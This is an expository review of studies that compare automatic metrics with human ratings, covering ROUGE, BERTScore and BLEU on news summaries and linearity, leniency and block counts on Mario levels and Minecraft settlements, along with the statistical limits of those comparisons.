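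By then many researchers were relying on the older metrics alone. Mariño and colleagues list generators whose makers evaluated them only by computation, including Shaker and colleagues' generator, later work on Launchpad, and several systems that learned patterns from the original game. In 2017 Summerville and colleagues introduced their collection, which included linearity and leniency, as "metrics for evaluating the quality of platform game levels". They did not expect the metrics to replace player studies, and they checked them against players' ratings, which almost nobody had done in the seven years since Smith and Whitehead's paper.

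## Studies that compare ROUGE with human ratings of summaries

Linearity and leniency went seven years with hardly any checks against players' ratings, but Lin published the ROUGE formulas in 2004 together with their correlations with human marks, many of them above 0.9. From 2019 onwards, other researchers made similar comparisons using news summaries by neural networks and mostly found weaker correlations. ROUGE had hardly changed, but the summaries, the references and the questions that raters answered were all different.

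### The original validation

Lin took his human ratings from the 2001 to 2003 rounds of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored. The tasks ranged from ten-word summaries of one article to 400-word summaries of several.

The DUC judges marked coverage by going through one human-written summary, sentence by sentence or clause by clause, and looking for its content in the system's summary. ROUGE recall measures nearly the same thing by matching words, so a high correlation with coverage scores is good evidence that word matching can replace a judge who looks for overlap with a reference summary.

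On 100-word summaries of single articles, ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation with the judges' scores of 0.76 in 2001 (12 systems) and 0.98 in 2002 (14 systems). For ROUGE-2, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99. Lin thought the correlations might be higher in 2002 because the judges had marked 295 summaries per system instead of 149. On the ten-word summaries of 2003, the correlation was 0.96 for ROUGE-1, 0.75 for ROUGE-2 and 0.51 for ROUGE-9. ROUGE-9 had very little to count because a ten-word summary contains only two nine-word sequences.

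ROUGE did much worse on 100-word summaries of several articles. ROUGE-1's correlations for the three years were 0.48, 0.66 and 0.58. With the 14 systems of 2001, a correlation has to exceed 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 95% level, so that year's 0.48 could be chance. Removing very common words before counting raised the correlations to 0.86, 0.77 and 0.71. Lin pointed out that the judges had marked only about 30 summaries per system in two of the three years, which makes the human averages unstable too. He called this kind of summary an open problem.

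### Ratings of neural summaries

By 2019 most researchers were testing their summarization systems on CNN and Daily Mail articles, using the highlights published with the articles as reference summaries. The systems were either extractive, copying whole sentences or passages from the article, or abstractive, generating new sentences.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) used existing ratings of five summaries, four by systems and one by a person, for each of 500 of these articles. Stemming and removing common words both improved the ROUGE variants' correlation with the overall quality ratings, but it still reached only about 0.3 for individual summaries.

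Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, found an even weaker relationship. They had five people rate each summary that 13 systems produced for 100 articles, scoring it for relevance, consistency with the article, fluency and coherence. Across the individual scores, no ROUGE variant had a Pearson correlation above 0.08 with any of the four. The researchers suspected that noise in the ratings was hiding a relationship, so they also compared how ROUGE and the raters ranked the models. Kendall's τ was between 0.25 and 0.31, which means the rankings agreed on roughly 63% to 66% of pairs of models. The correlation was higher among the extractive systems (0.34 to 0.49), but there were only three of them.

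They also read 200 summaries by abstractive systems and found factual errors in 60. One article described a teacher who tackled a gunman at his school, but in the summary the teacher opened fire. The summary got his name, the school and the day right, so it would match most of the words in an accurate reference.

The raters in that experiment were ordinary English speakers, who can rate summaries very differently from experts. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles. Five online workers and three people experienced in summarisation research rated every summary. The online workers' average ratings had a correlation close to zero with the experts' averages. One summary included the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 out of 5 for fluency but 5 for consistency, since its facts were right. The online workers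 gave it 2.8 and 3.2, perhaps because they answered every question from one general impression.

If the raters in 2019 behaved in the same way, their noise alone would have pulled every correlation towards zero. Fabbri and colleagues therefore used only the expert ratings to test metrics. Even the experts agreed only modestly at first (0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they rechecked outlying marks and could see one another's scores.

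The table shows some of the system-level results as Kendall's τ. In every row except the last, the metric compared each summary with eleven references.

| Metric | Coherence | Relevance | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
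| BERTScore, F1 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Copying density | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

BLEU is a word-matching metric from machine translation that emphasises precision, and chrF matches sequences of characters. Copying density, which does not use the references, measures the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article.

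Coherence has the lowest correlations for most of these metrics, as expected, since shuffling a summary's sentences barely changes its ROUGE score. The relatively high correlations for consistency are harder to explain, because ROUGE doesn't compare the summary with the article it is supposed to be consistent with. Copying may help explain them. Copying density predicts consistency better than ROUGE-1 does (0.65 against 0.53), presumably because a system that copies long passages seldom gets its facts wrong. The references also borrow much of their wording from the articles, so copying raises ROUGE as well. Fabbri and colleagues give a similar explanation, that most of the systems did little rewriting. ROUGE may correlate much less with consistency when systems write in their own words.

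For two of the systems, the ROUGE ranking was the reverse of the experts' ranking on coherence. Lead-3, the simplest summariser, copies the first three sentences of the article. Fast-abs-rl, a neural system, picks out important sentences and rewrites them. Fast-abs-rl had a slightly higher ROUGE-1 score, 40.6 against 39.9, but the experts rated lead-3 much higher for coherence, at 4.16 out of 5 against 2.38.

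*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), by Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, is more favourable to ROUGE. It covers 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive, and rates only their selection of content. Raters checked which short statements drawn from the reference appeared in each summary. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* reports a system-level τ of 0.73 between ROUGE and these ratings, known as REALSumm, and 0.45 between ROUGE and the relevance ratings in SummEval. The two collections differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the DUC results. ROUGE agrees best with human ratings when raters are also looking for content that a summary shares with a reference.

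| Ratings | Systems | What people marked | Comparison | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, one article, 2002 | 14 | Content shared with a reference | Systems, Pearson | 0.98 |
| Lin, several articles, 2001 | 14 | Content shared with a reference | Systems, Pearson | 0.48 |
| *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* | 4, plus a person | Overall quality | Single summaries | About 0.3 |
| Kryściński and colleagues | 13 | Four qualities | Single summaries, Pearson | 0.06 to 0.08 |
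| *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* | 25 | Content shared with a reference | Systems, Kendall | 0.73 |
| Fabbri and colleagues | 16 | Four qualities | Systems, Kendall | 0.25 to 0.53 |

### Why the correlations fell

Part of the fall comes from the change of coefficient. Kendall's τ is usually smaller than Pearson's r on the same data. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the two are related by

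r = sin(π × τ ÷ 2)

A τ of 0.73 then corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.91, and a τ of 0.53 to about 0.74. The REALSumm result is therefore not far from the better DUC results. The SummEval τ of 0.25 for coherence is still low after conversion, at about 0.38.

Averaging explains another part of the difference between these figures. Lin's figures are all for system averages, in which ROUGE's errors and judges' inconsistencies largely cancel out, while the lowest figures in the table are for individual summaries. Kryściński and colleagues cite 2012 work by Owczarzak and others, who found that inconsistent judging barely affected how systems ranked but did affect how individual summaries ranked.

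The value of τ also depends on how widely the systems vary in quality. Suppose a study compares two poor systems, two middling ones and two good ones, and a metric ranks the three groups correctly but can only guess within each group. Of the 15 possible comparisons, it gets all 12 between groups right and, on average, half of the other three, so its expected τ is (13.5 − 1.5)/15 = 0.8. A metric can therefore have a high τ without being able to choose between two systems of similar quality.

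The REALSumm systems form low, medium and high groups by ROUGE, about five points apart, plus one outlier. The 13 systems that Kryściński and colleagues tested all scored between 39.5 and 41.6 on ROUGE-1, and the lead-3 baseline scored 40.2. Much of the researchers' difficulty was that these scores were too close to separate the systems meaningfully.

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested ROUGE under the conditions in which people use it. They surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically beat earlier ones by 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then recomputed ROUGE's correlation with human ratings (τ) using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by at most that much. It dropped from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval and from 0.73 to 0.0 on REALSumm. A typical published improvement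 in ROUGE was therefore almost no evidence that people would prefer the new system.

The sample is small, though. SummEval's 16 systems make 120 pairs, and only about 24 are within half a point. A τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE ordered about 13 of the 24 pairs the same way the raters did. The human ratings are also least reliable for these close pairs. Deutsch and his co-authors ranked the systems twice from the human scores, each time on a random draw of 100 articles, and the two rankings correlated at no more than about 0.85. Some of ROUGE's apparent errors on close pairs must therefore be errors in the human ranking. Deutsch's team calls its figures the best available estimates and asks for more ratings that compare similar systems directly.

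A gap of five or ten ROUGE points usually reflects a difference that people notice, and these studies don't conclude that the metric is worthless. Any single small gain may not reflect better summaries, but a steady rise over several years probably does.

Lin's systems were probably weaker as well as more varied, which would have made them easier for ROUGE to rank. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Maxime Peyrard, who studied summaries from DUC's successor, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC). The standard metrics agreed with one another about summaries in the range of quality found there, but disagreed sharply about better ones. Almost any formula can detect a bad summary that misses the subject altogether, but counting words helps much less in comparing two good summaries that differ in emphasis or readability.

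All these experiments score existing outputs, so their correlations describe how ROUGE and quality went together among those particular summaries. The correlations may not hold for a system trained on ROUGE, which can produce kinds of summaries that the collection never contained. At least five of the SummEval systems had used ROUGE as all or part of their training reward, and the experts' coherence ratings for them ranged from 2.28 to 3.71. These systems differ in almost everything else, so measuring the effect of the reward would require an experiment that changes only the reward.

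### References that people rate poorly

ROUGE can only be as good as the reference summaries it uses. DUC had people write summaries to serve as references, while the later collections used text that publishers had already printed.

Kryściński and colleagues searched the CNN and Daily Mail references for obvious faults, such as links, placeholder text and stray web code, and found faults in 4.2% of the test set and 5.9% of the validation set. One reference, for a story about the footballer Michael Carrick, ends with a link to a piece about his team's Christmas party. A simple search finds only faults with a recognisable form, so the true share is higher. XSum, another collection, uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference for the rest. Cao (2021), in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*, notes that some of these sentences contain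 information that readers cannot infer from the remaining text, so a summariser that keeps strictly to that text will lose marks.

The experts in SummEval rated the references alongside the systems' summaries, without much enthusiasm. Lead-3 beat the references on all four qualities:

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
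| Reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

Fabbri and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the dataset was made. Its makers joined separate bullet points into a paragraph, which reduces coherence, and left in links and teasers for other articles, which the experts treated as invented facts.

Stiennon and colleagues found the same preference in the news experiment in their appendix. Their raters gave the first three sentences an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the reference 5.54, even though they had been told to put less weight on fluency so as not to penalise references that were originally bullet points. Much of lead-3's advantage came from its length, however. Adjusting for length lowered its score to 5.68, which leaves only a fifth of the gap. Fabbri and colleagues made no such adjustment, so lead-3's advantage in SummEval is probably somewhat inflated too. Even so, a reference that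 does no better than the opening of the article is a strange standard for judging summaries.

*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) suggests that differences in wording are not the main reason ROUGE fails to predict human ratings, since people who carefully compared summaries with their references could not reliably predict the ratings either. Its metric, QAEval, generates questions from the reference and checks how many of them the summary answers. In one experiment, people answered the questions and checked the answers instead, which removes most of the errors a program would make. The human version's scores correlated with quality ratings of single summaries at about 0.6 on the TAC data but only about 0.2 on the CNN and Daily Mail data. These numbers are rough, because the experiment used just ten inputs from each source and only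 four systems from TAC.

Improving the reference summaries helped ROUGE match human ratings in at least one experiment. Oliva and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Zhang and others collected ratings of summaries written by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. ROUGE-L correlated better with the ratings of faithfulness when they replaced the original references with summaries by freelance writers.

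Even a clean reference summary would reflect one person's choice of what to include. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to mark the sentences in news articles that mattered most for a summary. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, of which an average of only 0.6 per article got three or more votes. When the summaries had to answer three set questions, that average rose to 1.4. This helps explain why human summaries of the same article overlap so little.

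### BERTScore and the comparison with translation

BERTScore was meant to give credit for the same meaning expressed in different words. It pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking the surrounding sentences into account, so "arena" can earn credit where the other text has "stadium".

The reported gain over ROUGE varies by source. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* reports a τ of 0.77 for BERTScore on SummEval, well above ROUGE's 0.45. For the fifth of system pairs with the closest scores, BERTScore's τ was 0.42 and ROUGE's was 0.08. That gap amounts to only about four pairs, since BERTScore ordered about 17 of 24 correctly and ROUGE about 13. The two sets of 24 pairs also differ, because each metric's own scores determine which pairs are closest.

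Fabbri and colleagues used the same relevance ratings and coefficient, and found correlations of 0.43 for BERTScore's F1 version and 0.41 for ROUGE-1. Neither paper explains the difference, but they scored the summaries differently, which apparently can matter more than the choice of metric. The versions of BERTScore also behave very differently, so readers need to know which one a paper used. On consistency, the recall version had the highest correlation of any BERTScore variant (0.66), the F1 version had almost none (0.04) and the precision version was slightly negative (−0.19). chrF, which does not take meaning into account, beat all three on coherence and relevance.

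BERTScore shares some of ROUGE's faults. Oliva and colleagues note that sentences with opposite meanings can get similar numerical representations, for instance when one contains a "not". "The council approved the plan" may therefore score well against "the council rejected the plan". BERTScore also needs a reference, so a reference that mentions a footballer's Christmas party distorts its scores too.

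Translation researchers test metrics more regularly. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) gathers human ratings of competing systems every year, which gives researchers new data for testing metrics. The BERTScore paper tested its metric on three of these sets, from 2016 to 2018. BLEU, the field's long-standing metric, dates from 2002 and has a record similar to ROUGE's. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that a few unusually bad or good systems had a disproportionate influence on the correlations, and that BLEU's results got worse when they were removed. Metrics also did worse when they had to rank only the best systems. Unlike a summary, a translation must convey everything in the original, so the difficulty of choosing what to include can't fully explain the similar pattern.

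BLEU's results on summaries also suggest that the correlations differ because the data differ. Kryściński and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison by Yvette Graham in which BLEU correlated strongly with human assessments on the DUC collections. On SummEval, BLEU's correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.33.

### GPT-3 and later models

The systems in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019 and were all trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so its correlation coefficients describe an earlier kind of system. Most language models today write a summary from an instruction, without special training on a newspaper's highlights, and their summaries need not match the style of those highlights.

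Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) studied the start of this change in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. Oliva and colleagues report that people in the study preferred GPT-3's summaries, while reference-based metrics ranked them below those of older systems. This is worse than the near-zero correlations on close pairs, because a reversed ranking leads researchers to the wrong system instead of just giving them no guidance. The older systems probably scored higher on ROUGE because they had learned to write like the references and GPT-3 had not.

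In August 2025, Oliva and colleagues reviewed this literature and found that a metric's correlation with human ratings varied with the dataset, the references, the raters' expertise and the quality being rated. Researchers had also often first tested newer metrics on different tasks, using different correlation coefficients. Oliva and colleagues consider the search for one perfect metric misguided, and they think language-model judges are inconsistent too. The review contains no new ratings, and its evidence on news summaries covers no model later than GPT-3.

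More recent ratings suggest that it is now even harder to compare systems by word matching. The average fluency ratings that Casola and colleagues collected in 2025 were all within 0.14 points of one another, while those in SummEval ranged from 3.65 to 4.94. A researcher choosing between two current models is therefore probably comparing systems of similar quality, and ROUGE did little better than chance on such pairs in the older data.

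## Player and jury studies of game-level metrics

Many studies have compared ROUGE with human ratings, but only a few have compared level metrics with them. In the three main studies of level metrics, players rated Mario levels in 2015 and 2017, and juries scored Minecraft settlements for a comparison published in 2021. Some correlations between the metrics and the human scores are close to zero, and others exceed 0.8. These differences are due as much to the choice of levels as to the choice of metrics.

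### Four Mario generators and 37 players

Mariño and colleagues asked whether a player study would lead to the same conclusions as the metrics linearity, leniency, density and compression distance. They tested four generators of Infinite Mario Bros. levels. The Notch generator places enemies and other challenges at random according to a difficulty setting. Two versions of HCTA, a generator by some of the same researchers, join short Notch levels that people have rated for difficulty. The parabolic version makes a level harder up to a peak and then easier again, while the random version varies the difficulty irregularly. ORE, by another team, produces levels with a different structure.

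The 37 volunteers each played a practice level and then one level from every generator, which gave 148 rated levels. After each level, they rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that it was enjoyable, had good visual aesthetics and was difficult. A score of 1 means strong agreement, so lower scores mean more enjoyable, better-looking and harder levels. The metrics run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most lenient, linear, dense or varied.

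| Generator | Leniency | Linearity | Density | Compression distance | Enjoyment | Aesthetics | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCTA, parabolic | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 2.24 | 2.32 | 3.46 |
| HCTA, random | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 2.70 | 2.38 | 3.38 |
| Notch | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 2.62 | 2.92 | 3.84 |
| ORE | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.27 |

The two versions of HCTA have nearly the same scores on all four metrics, but players enjoyed the parabolic version's levels more (2.24 against 2.70). The versions differ in how they order easy and hard sections, which leniency and density do not measure.

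The evidence for the difference in enjoyment is not very strong, though. The difference is about a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation, and the researchers give its p-value only as below 0.05. It is also one of six comparisons between pairs of generators, and they report no correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for the parabolic version's lead over ORE is much stronger (p below 0.001), but those two generators also differ on most of the metrics.

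Across the 148 individual levels, none of the metrics correlated with enjoyment. Linearity correlated with aesthetics (Spearman 0.18) and leniency with difficulty (0.199). Both correlations are statistically significant but weak, since squaring them suggests that each metric accounts for only 3% or 4% of the variation in the ratings. The linearity result would also be hard to use in practice, because its sign means that more linear levels looked slightly worse to players, yet ORE, the least linear generator, got the worst marks for aesthetics.

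Density does better on the averages, putting the four generators in exactly the order in which players ranked their aesthetics. Four generators are too few to show that, as with summaries, a metric can order systems well without ordering single outputs well. The table has 12 pairings of a metric with a rating, each with a 1 in 12 chance of a perfect match or a perfect reversal, so luck alone would produce about one.

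The design of the experiment partly explains leniency's weak correlation with difficulty (0.199). To compare enjoyment fairly, the researchers had adjusted the Notch and HCTA generators by hand until their levels seemed about as hard as ORE's. That removed most of the differences in difficulty between generators, which leniency might otherwise have predicted. The correlation would probably be higher for levels that range from very easy to very hard.

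The tuning only partly explains why leniency tracked perceived difficulty poorly. Within each generator, the difficulty ratings still had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.4 points, which is wide for a seven-point scale. Some of that spread presumably came from differences in players' skill, which no metric computed from the level alone can predict. But leniency also varied widely between generators (from 0.45 to 0.77), even though players' difficulty ratings did not differ significantly between them. The researchers' impression of the levels, which they used for the tuning, predicted perceived difficulty better than the leniency formula did.

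Mariño and colleagues concluded that the metrics are suitable for a quick first look at a generator but cannot replace a player study. They thought compression distance could be particularly useful for measuring variety, because a player would have to play many levels from one generator to judge their variety.

### Ratings of short Mario levels

Summerville and colleagues tested their 85 new metrics, along with four older ones, on a much larger set of ratings. Reis, Lelis and Gal, who developed HCTA, had collected the ratings in 2015. They used the Notch generator to make 2,000 levels at various difficulty settings, each 20 tiles wide and 15 high, about a tenth of the length of a typical Super Mario Bros. level. Volunteers played 1,437 of them and submitted 2,715 evaluations, on average fewer than two per level, again on seven-point scales for difficulty, aesthetics and enjoyment. The volunteers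 were anonymous, so the best available estimate of their number is 125, the number of play sessions.

Two other volunteers gave their names and rated 453 of the same levels, and one of them rated 38 levels twice. Their ratings show how closely people agree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. The table compares these correlations with those of the best single metric for each quality.

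| Quality | Best metric | Metric and ratings | Two volunteers | One volunteer, twice | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Number of enemies | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Enjoyment | Number of enemies | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Aesthetics | Power-ups | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Summerville and colleagues treat the agreement between the two volunteers as an upper bound. By that standard, counting enemies predicts enjoyment almost as well as asking a second person does. As with summaries, however, a metric could exceed that bound by being less erratic than a second person. Suppose that each rating is the sum of an opinion that both people share and some independent noise of equal size. The correlation between the shared opinion and one person's ratings is then

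limit = √(correlation between the two people)

This formula gives the last column. It leaves much more room for improvement on enjoyment (0.42 against 0.67) than the direct comparison does. These limits are rough because they depend on two volunteers and 453 levels, while the metrics' correlations come from the whole collection.

One volunteer rated 38 levels twice, and their two sets of difficulty ratings agreed less (0.75) than the two volunteers' ratings agreed with each other (0.80). The researchers suggest this is because a level feels easier the second time, but with so few levels the gap could easily be due to chance.

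The number of enemies was the best predictor of both difficulty and enjoyment. Leniency reached 0.53 for difficulty, well below the enemy count, although its formula includes the number of enemies. Its weights for gaps, cannons and power-ups apparently made the prediction worse. For aesthetics, three metrics tied at 0.23: whether the level has any power-ups, their average distance along the level, and their average height. The researchers think players like a reward that comes late and takes some effort to reach. Because the three metrics tied, the presence of a power-up may explain much of the result.

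The two metrics that use an A* search, the number of required jumps and the path length, had small negative correlations with difficulty ratings (−0.20 and −0.12). The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought obstacles would lengthen the path and make a level harder. Pipes were also associated with lower difficulty ratings, so many of the extra jumps may have been over harmless scenery.

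Some of the other correlations are easy to misread. Levels whose enemies were spread out horizontally got higher difficulty ratings (0.50), but mostly because they contained more enemies. In a model that also included the number of enemies, a wider spread made a level slightly easier, which makes sense because a tight group is harder to get past. Less symmetrical levels got higher ratings for aesthetics (0.19), but an empty level is perfectly symmetrical, so the metric was largely detecting empty levels. An earlier system by Mariño and Lelis had produced attractive symmetrical levels by comparing only arrangements of the same objects.

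The researchers combined the metrics using LASSO, a kind of regression that drops inputs that add little. It kept 12 of the 89 metrics for difficulty, 16 for aesthetics and 14 for enjoyment. The resulting models predicted the exact rating for 38%, 33% and 35% of levels, respectively, with average errors of 1.2 to 1.3 points. Random guessing among the seven ratings would be right 14% of the time. Always guessing 5, the most common rating for aesthetics and enjoyment, would be right more often and would be a fairer baseline.

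Some of the model's worst errors show the limits of counting. In one level, carnivorous plants emerge from two pipes. The model gave it the lowest possible difficulty, but a player who died there rated it 6. The researchers suspect that a plant caught the player in mid-jump. The model predicted that another level would be very hard because it has a dense cluster of enemies. However, one enemy soon walks off a ledge and leaves a clear path over the rest, so a patient player rated the level 2. In two other cases, the ratings were probably wrong. Players gave a difficulty of 7 to a level with a single, easily dodged enemy and to one where Mario cannot die, perhaps because they had read the scale backwards.

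### Whether the enemy count carries over

All 1,437 levels came from the Notch generator, whose difficulty setting determines how many enemies it places. Reis and his co-authors deliberately varied that setting, so the levels had between 0 and 15 enemies. An enemy count was bound to do well on such levels. Summerville and colleagues acknowledge that the result may just mean that this generator makes levels harder mainly by adding enemies. They planned to test levels from several generators next.

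The enemy count would do worse on a generator that relied on wide gaps or awkward platforms. Like leniency, it can't distinguish the invented levels A and B, which have four enemies each.

Level length is another reason for caution. A level 20 tiles wide takes seconds to play and has little room for a build-up or a rest, so counting its contents captures most of what happens in it. The levels that Mariño's 37 players rated were eight times as long, and the two versions of HCTA differed mainly in how difficulty changed over the level.

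Leniency's correlation with difficulty was 0.53 on the short Notch levels but 0.199 on the longer levels of similar difficulty, although both studies used the same weights. A metric's correlation can therefore change with the set of levels. The enemy count's correlation of 0.72 is good evidence for using it to sort short Notch levels, but levels from other generators would need their own ratings.

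### Minecraft settlements and their juries

A Minecraft settlement is a harder test for a metric than a Mario level because it has more parts and no endpoint for the player to reach. The annual settlement competition supplies both the generators and the human scores, and *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) notes that several evaluation studies have used it as a test bed. The competition received four entries in its first year and 20 in 2021, according to *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022).

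The organisers remove the makers' names before sending the settlements to the judges. Under the original rules in *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC), Settlement Generation Competition*, judges start at the centre of each map and explore on foot with monsters switched off. They can also inspect the untouched landscape to see what the program changed. The organisers give them sample questions for each of the four categories, such as whether the buildings use local materials or whether food is easy to get, but stress that these are not a checklist.

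Judges vary in how closely they examine settlements. In *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft*, one participant who watched videos that judges of the 2020 contest posted noticed that they spent different amounts of time on the settlements. The participant proposed publishing records of the judges' movements and holding a companion contest for programs that predict the human ranking.

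Hervé and Salge compared the juries' scores with automatic metrics in *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*. From the 18 entries of 2018 to 2020, they excluded two with a score of zero and six that did not work with their software, which left ten. They ran each generator at the same 20 places on a new map and averaged its metrics. Two generators kept crashing, so their averages come from 12 and 6 runs. For the human scores, they used the averages from the 8 to 11 judges who returned scores each year.

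The ten generators provide only ten data points, and the metrics and the juries' scores come from different maps. The researchers argue that an average over 20 places describes the generator, which is reasonable for a program that builds in the same style everywhere. The argument is less convincing for adaptability, since that score depends on how well a settlement suits its map.

Hervé and Salge had to adapt the older metrics to Minecraft. Linearity and density require platforms, so they defined a surface as any solid block with two empty blocks above it, where a player could stand. Leniency counts enemies, but Minecraft's enemies roam freely and are not part of the block data, so they replaced it with counts of useful kinds of block, divided by the number of blocks the program had added. One count covers functional blocks such as beds, chests and anvils, and others cover food, light, defence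 and decoration. They also counted the number of block types in each settlement. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations with the juries' scores.

| Metric | Overall | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional blocks | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Food | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Light | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
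| Types of block | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Decorative blocks | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Density | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Linearity, X axis | −0.19 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.37 | −0.24 |
| Linearity, Z axis | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The link between functional blocks and functionality makes sense because judges are guided to consider what a settlement offers the player, and beds and chests are part of that. The number of block types may reflect narrative because varied materials suggest more about who lives in a settlement. The count of decorative blocks was meant to capture aesthetics but had a correlation of only 0.32 with it, compared with 0.65 for functional blocks.

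Ten data points leave a lot of uncertainty even around the strongest results. A 95% interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.96. Hervé and Salge computed 14 metrics and compared each with five scores, which makes 70 correlations, and they report p-values below 0.01 for only five:

- functional blocks with the overall score and with functionality (both 0.002)
- food with the overall score (0.004) and with functionality (0.005)
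- types of block with narrative (0.005)

If no metric were related to the scores, about 0.7 of the 70 tests would give a p-value below 0.01 by chance, so five is more than expected. The five results are not independent, however, because the overall score is the average of the four categories and correlates with functionality at 0.87, and the food and functional counts correlate with each other at 0.78. None of the five passes a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0007. The researchers call the result relatively weak and say that some of the correlations may be due to chance.

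Even a real correlation would not show that beds and chests impressed the judges, because a team that furnishes its houses has probably also taken care over its roads and roofs. The four category scores are also hard to separate, since aesthetics correlates with narrative at 0.88 and with the overall score at 0.93. Judges may have let a general impression affect every score, or good programs may be good in most categories.

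### Counts and geometry

The three studies differ too much for their correlations to be compared directly, but some of the pattern repeats. The table shows the strongest result in each study for a metric that counts objects and a typical result for one that describes their arrangement.

| Study | People judged | Strongest count | Example of geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariño and colleagues | 148 Mario levels of similar difficulty | Leniency and difficulty, 0.20 | Linearity and aesthetics, 0.18 |
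| Summerville and colleagues | 1,437 short Mario levels | Enemies and difficulty, 0.72 | Density and aesthetics, 0.13 |
| Hervé and Salge | Settlements by ten programs | Functional blocks and functionality, 0.85 | Density and overall score, −0.24 |

Simple counts can track human judgement, but someone who knows the game has to choose what to count. Enemies make short Notch levels harder, and chests and beds make a settlement more useful. Neither count applies to games without those objects.

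Hervé and Salge designed several counts with the judges' criteria in mind, which probably helped. ROUGE similarly did best when raters were looking for overlap with a reference. But the decorative-block count failed, so choosing sensible objects to count isn't enough to track human judgement.

In Minecraft, linearity and density mostly described the landscape. The metrics covered the whole map of 256 by 256 blocks, and a few houses hardly change its average shape. Hervé and Salge measured how much information a single metric value gives about which generator made the settlement. With ten generators, the maximum is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The number of block types gave 3.13 bits and density gave 0.04. Linearity had correlations of opposite sign along the map's two horizontal axes, as one would expect if it measured mostly noise.

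Noise can't explain everything, because a metric can reliably identify a generator's style without measuring whether people like it. Average platform size, which the researchers introduced as an alternative to linearity, distinguished the generators better than functional blocks did (0.88 bits against 0.65), but its correlation with the overall score was only −0.33.

The geometric metrics had not done well in Mario either, so the change of game does not fully explain their weak results. LASSO did not select linearity as a predictor of any of the three qualities. Negative space, which unlike linearity depends on where Mario can go, did somewhat better, with correlations of 0.26 for enjoyment and 0.20 for aesthetics.

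Hervé and Salge mistakenly credit the success of leniency and enemy counts to the 2015 experiment with 37 players, but that finding comes from the 2017 study. The 2015 experiment didn't test an enemy count, and its result for leniency was weak.

### Studies since 2022

The largest recent study, *Not All the Same* (Berns, Volz and colleagues, 2024), examined how similar levels seem to people rather than how good they are. Each of its 456 participants made 100 choices about which of two levels more closely resembled a third. The levels came from the puzzle game Candy Crush Saga and the adventure game The Legend of Zelda, and participants saw them either as screenshots or as grids of coloured tiles. The study used 17 levels for each of the four combinations of game and format.

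The researchers used the choices to place the levels in a space where levels that people found similar are close together. They compared distances in that space with the distances given by 12 versions of seven metrics. They also checked how often each metric matched an individual person's choices.

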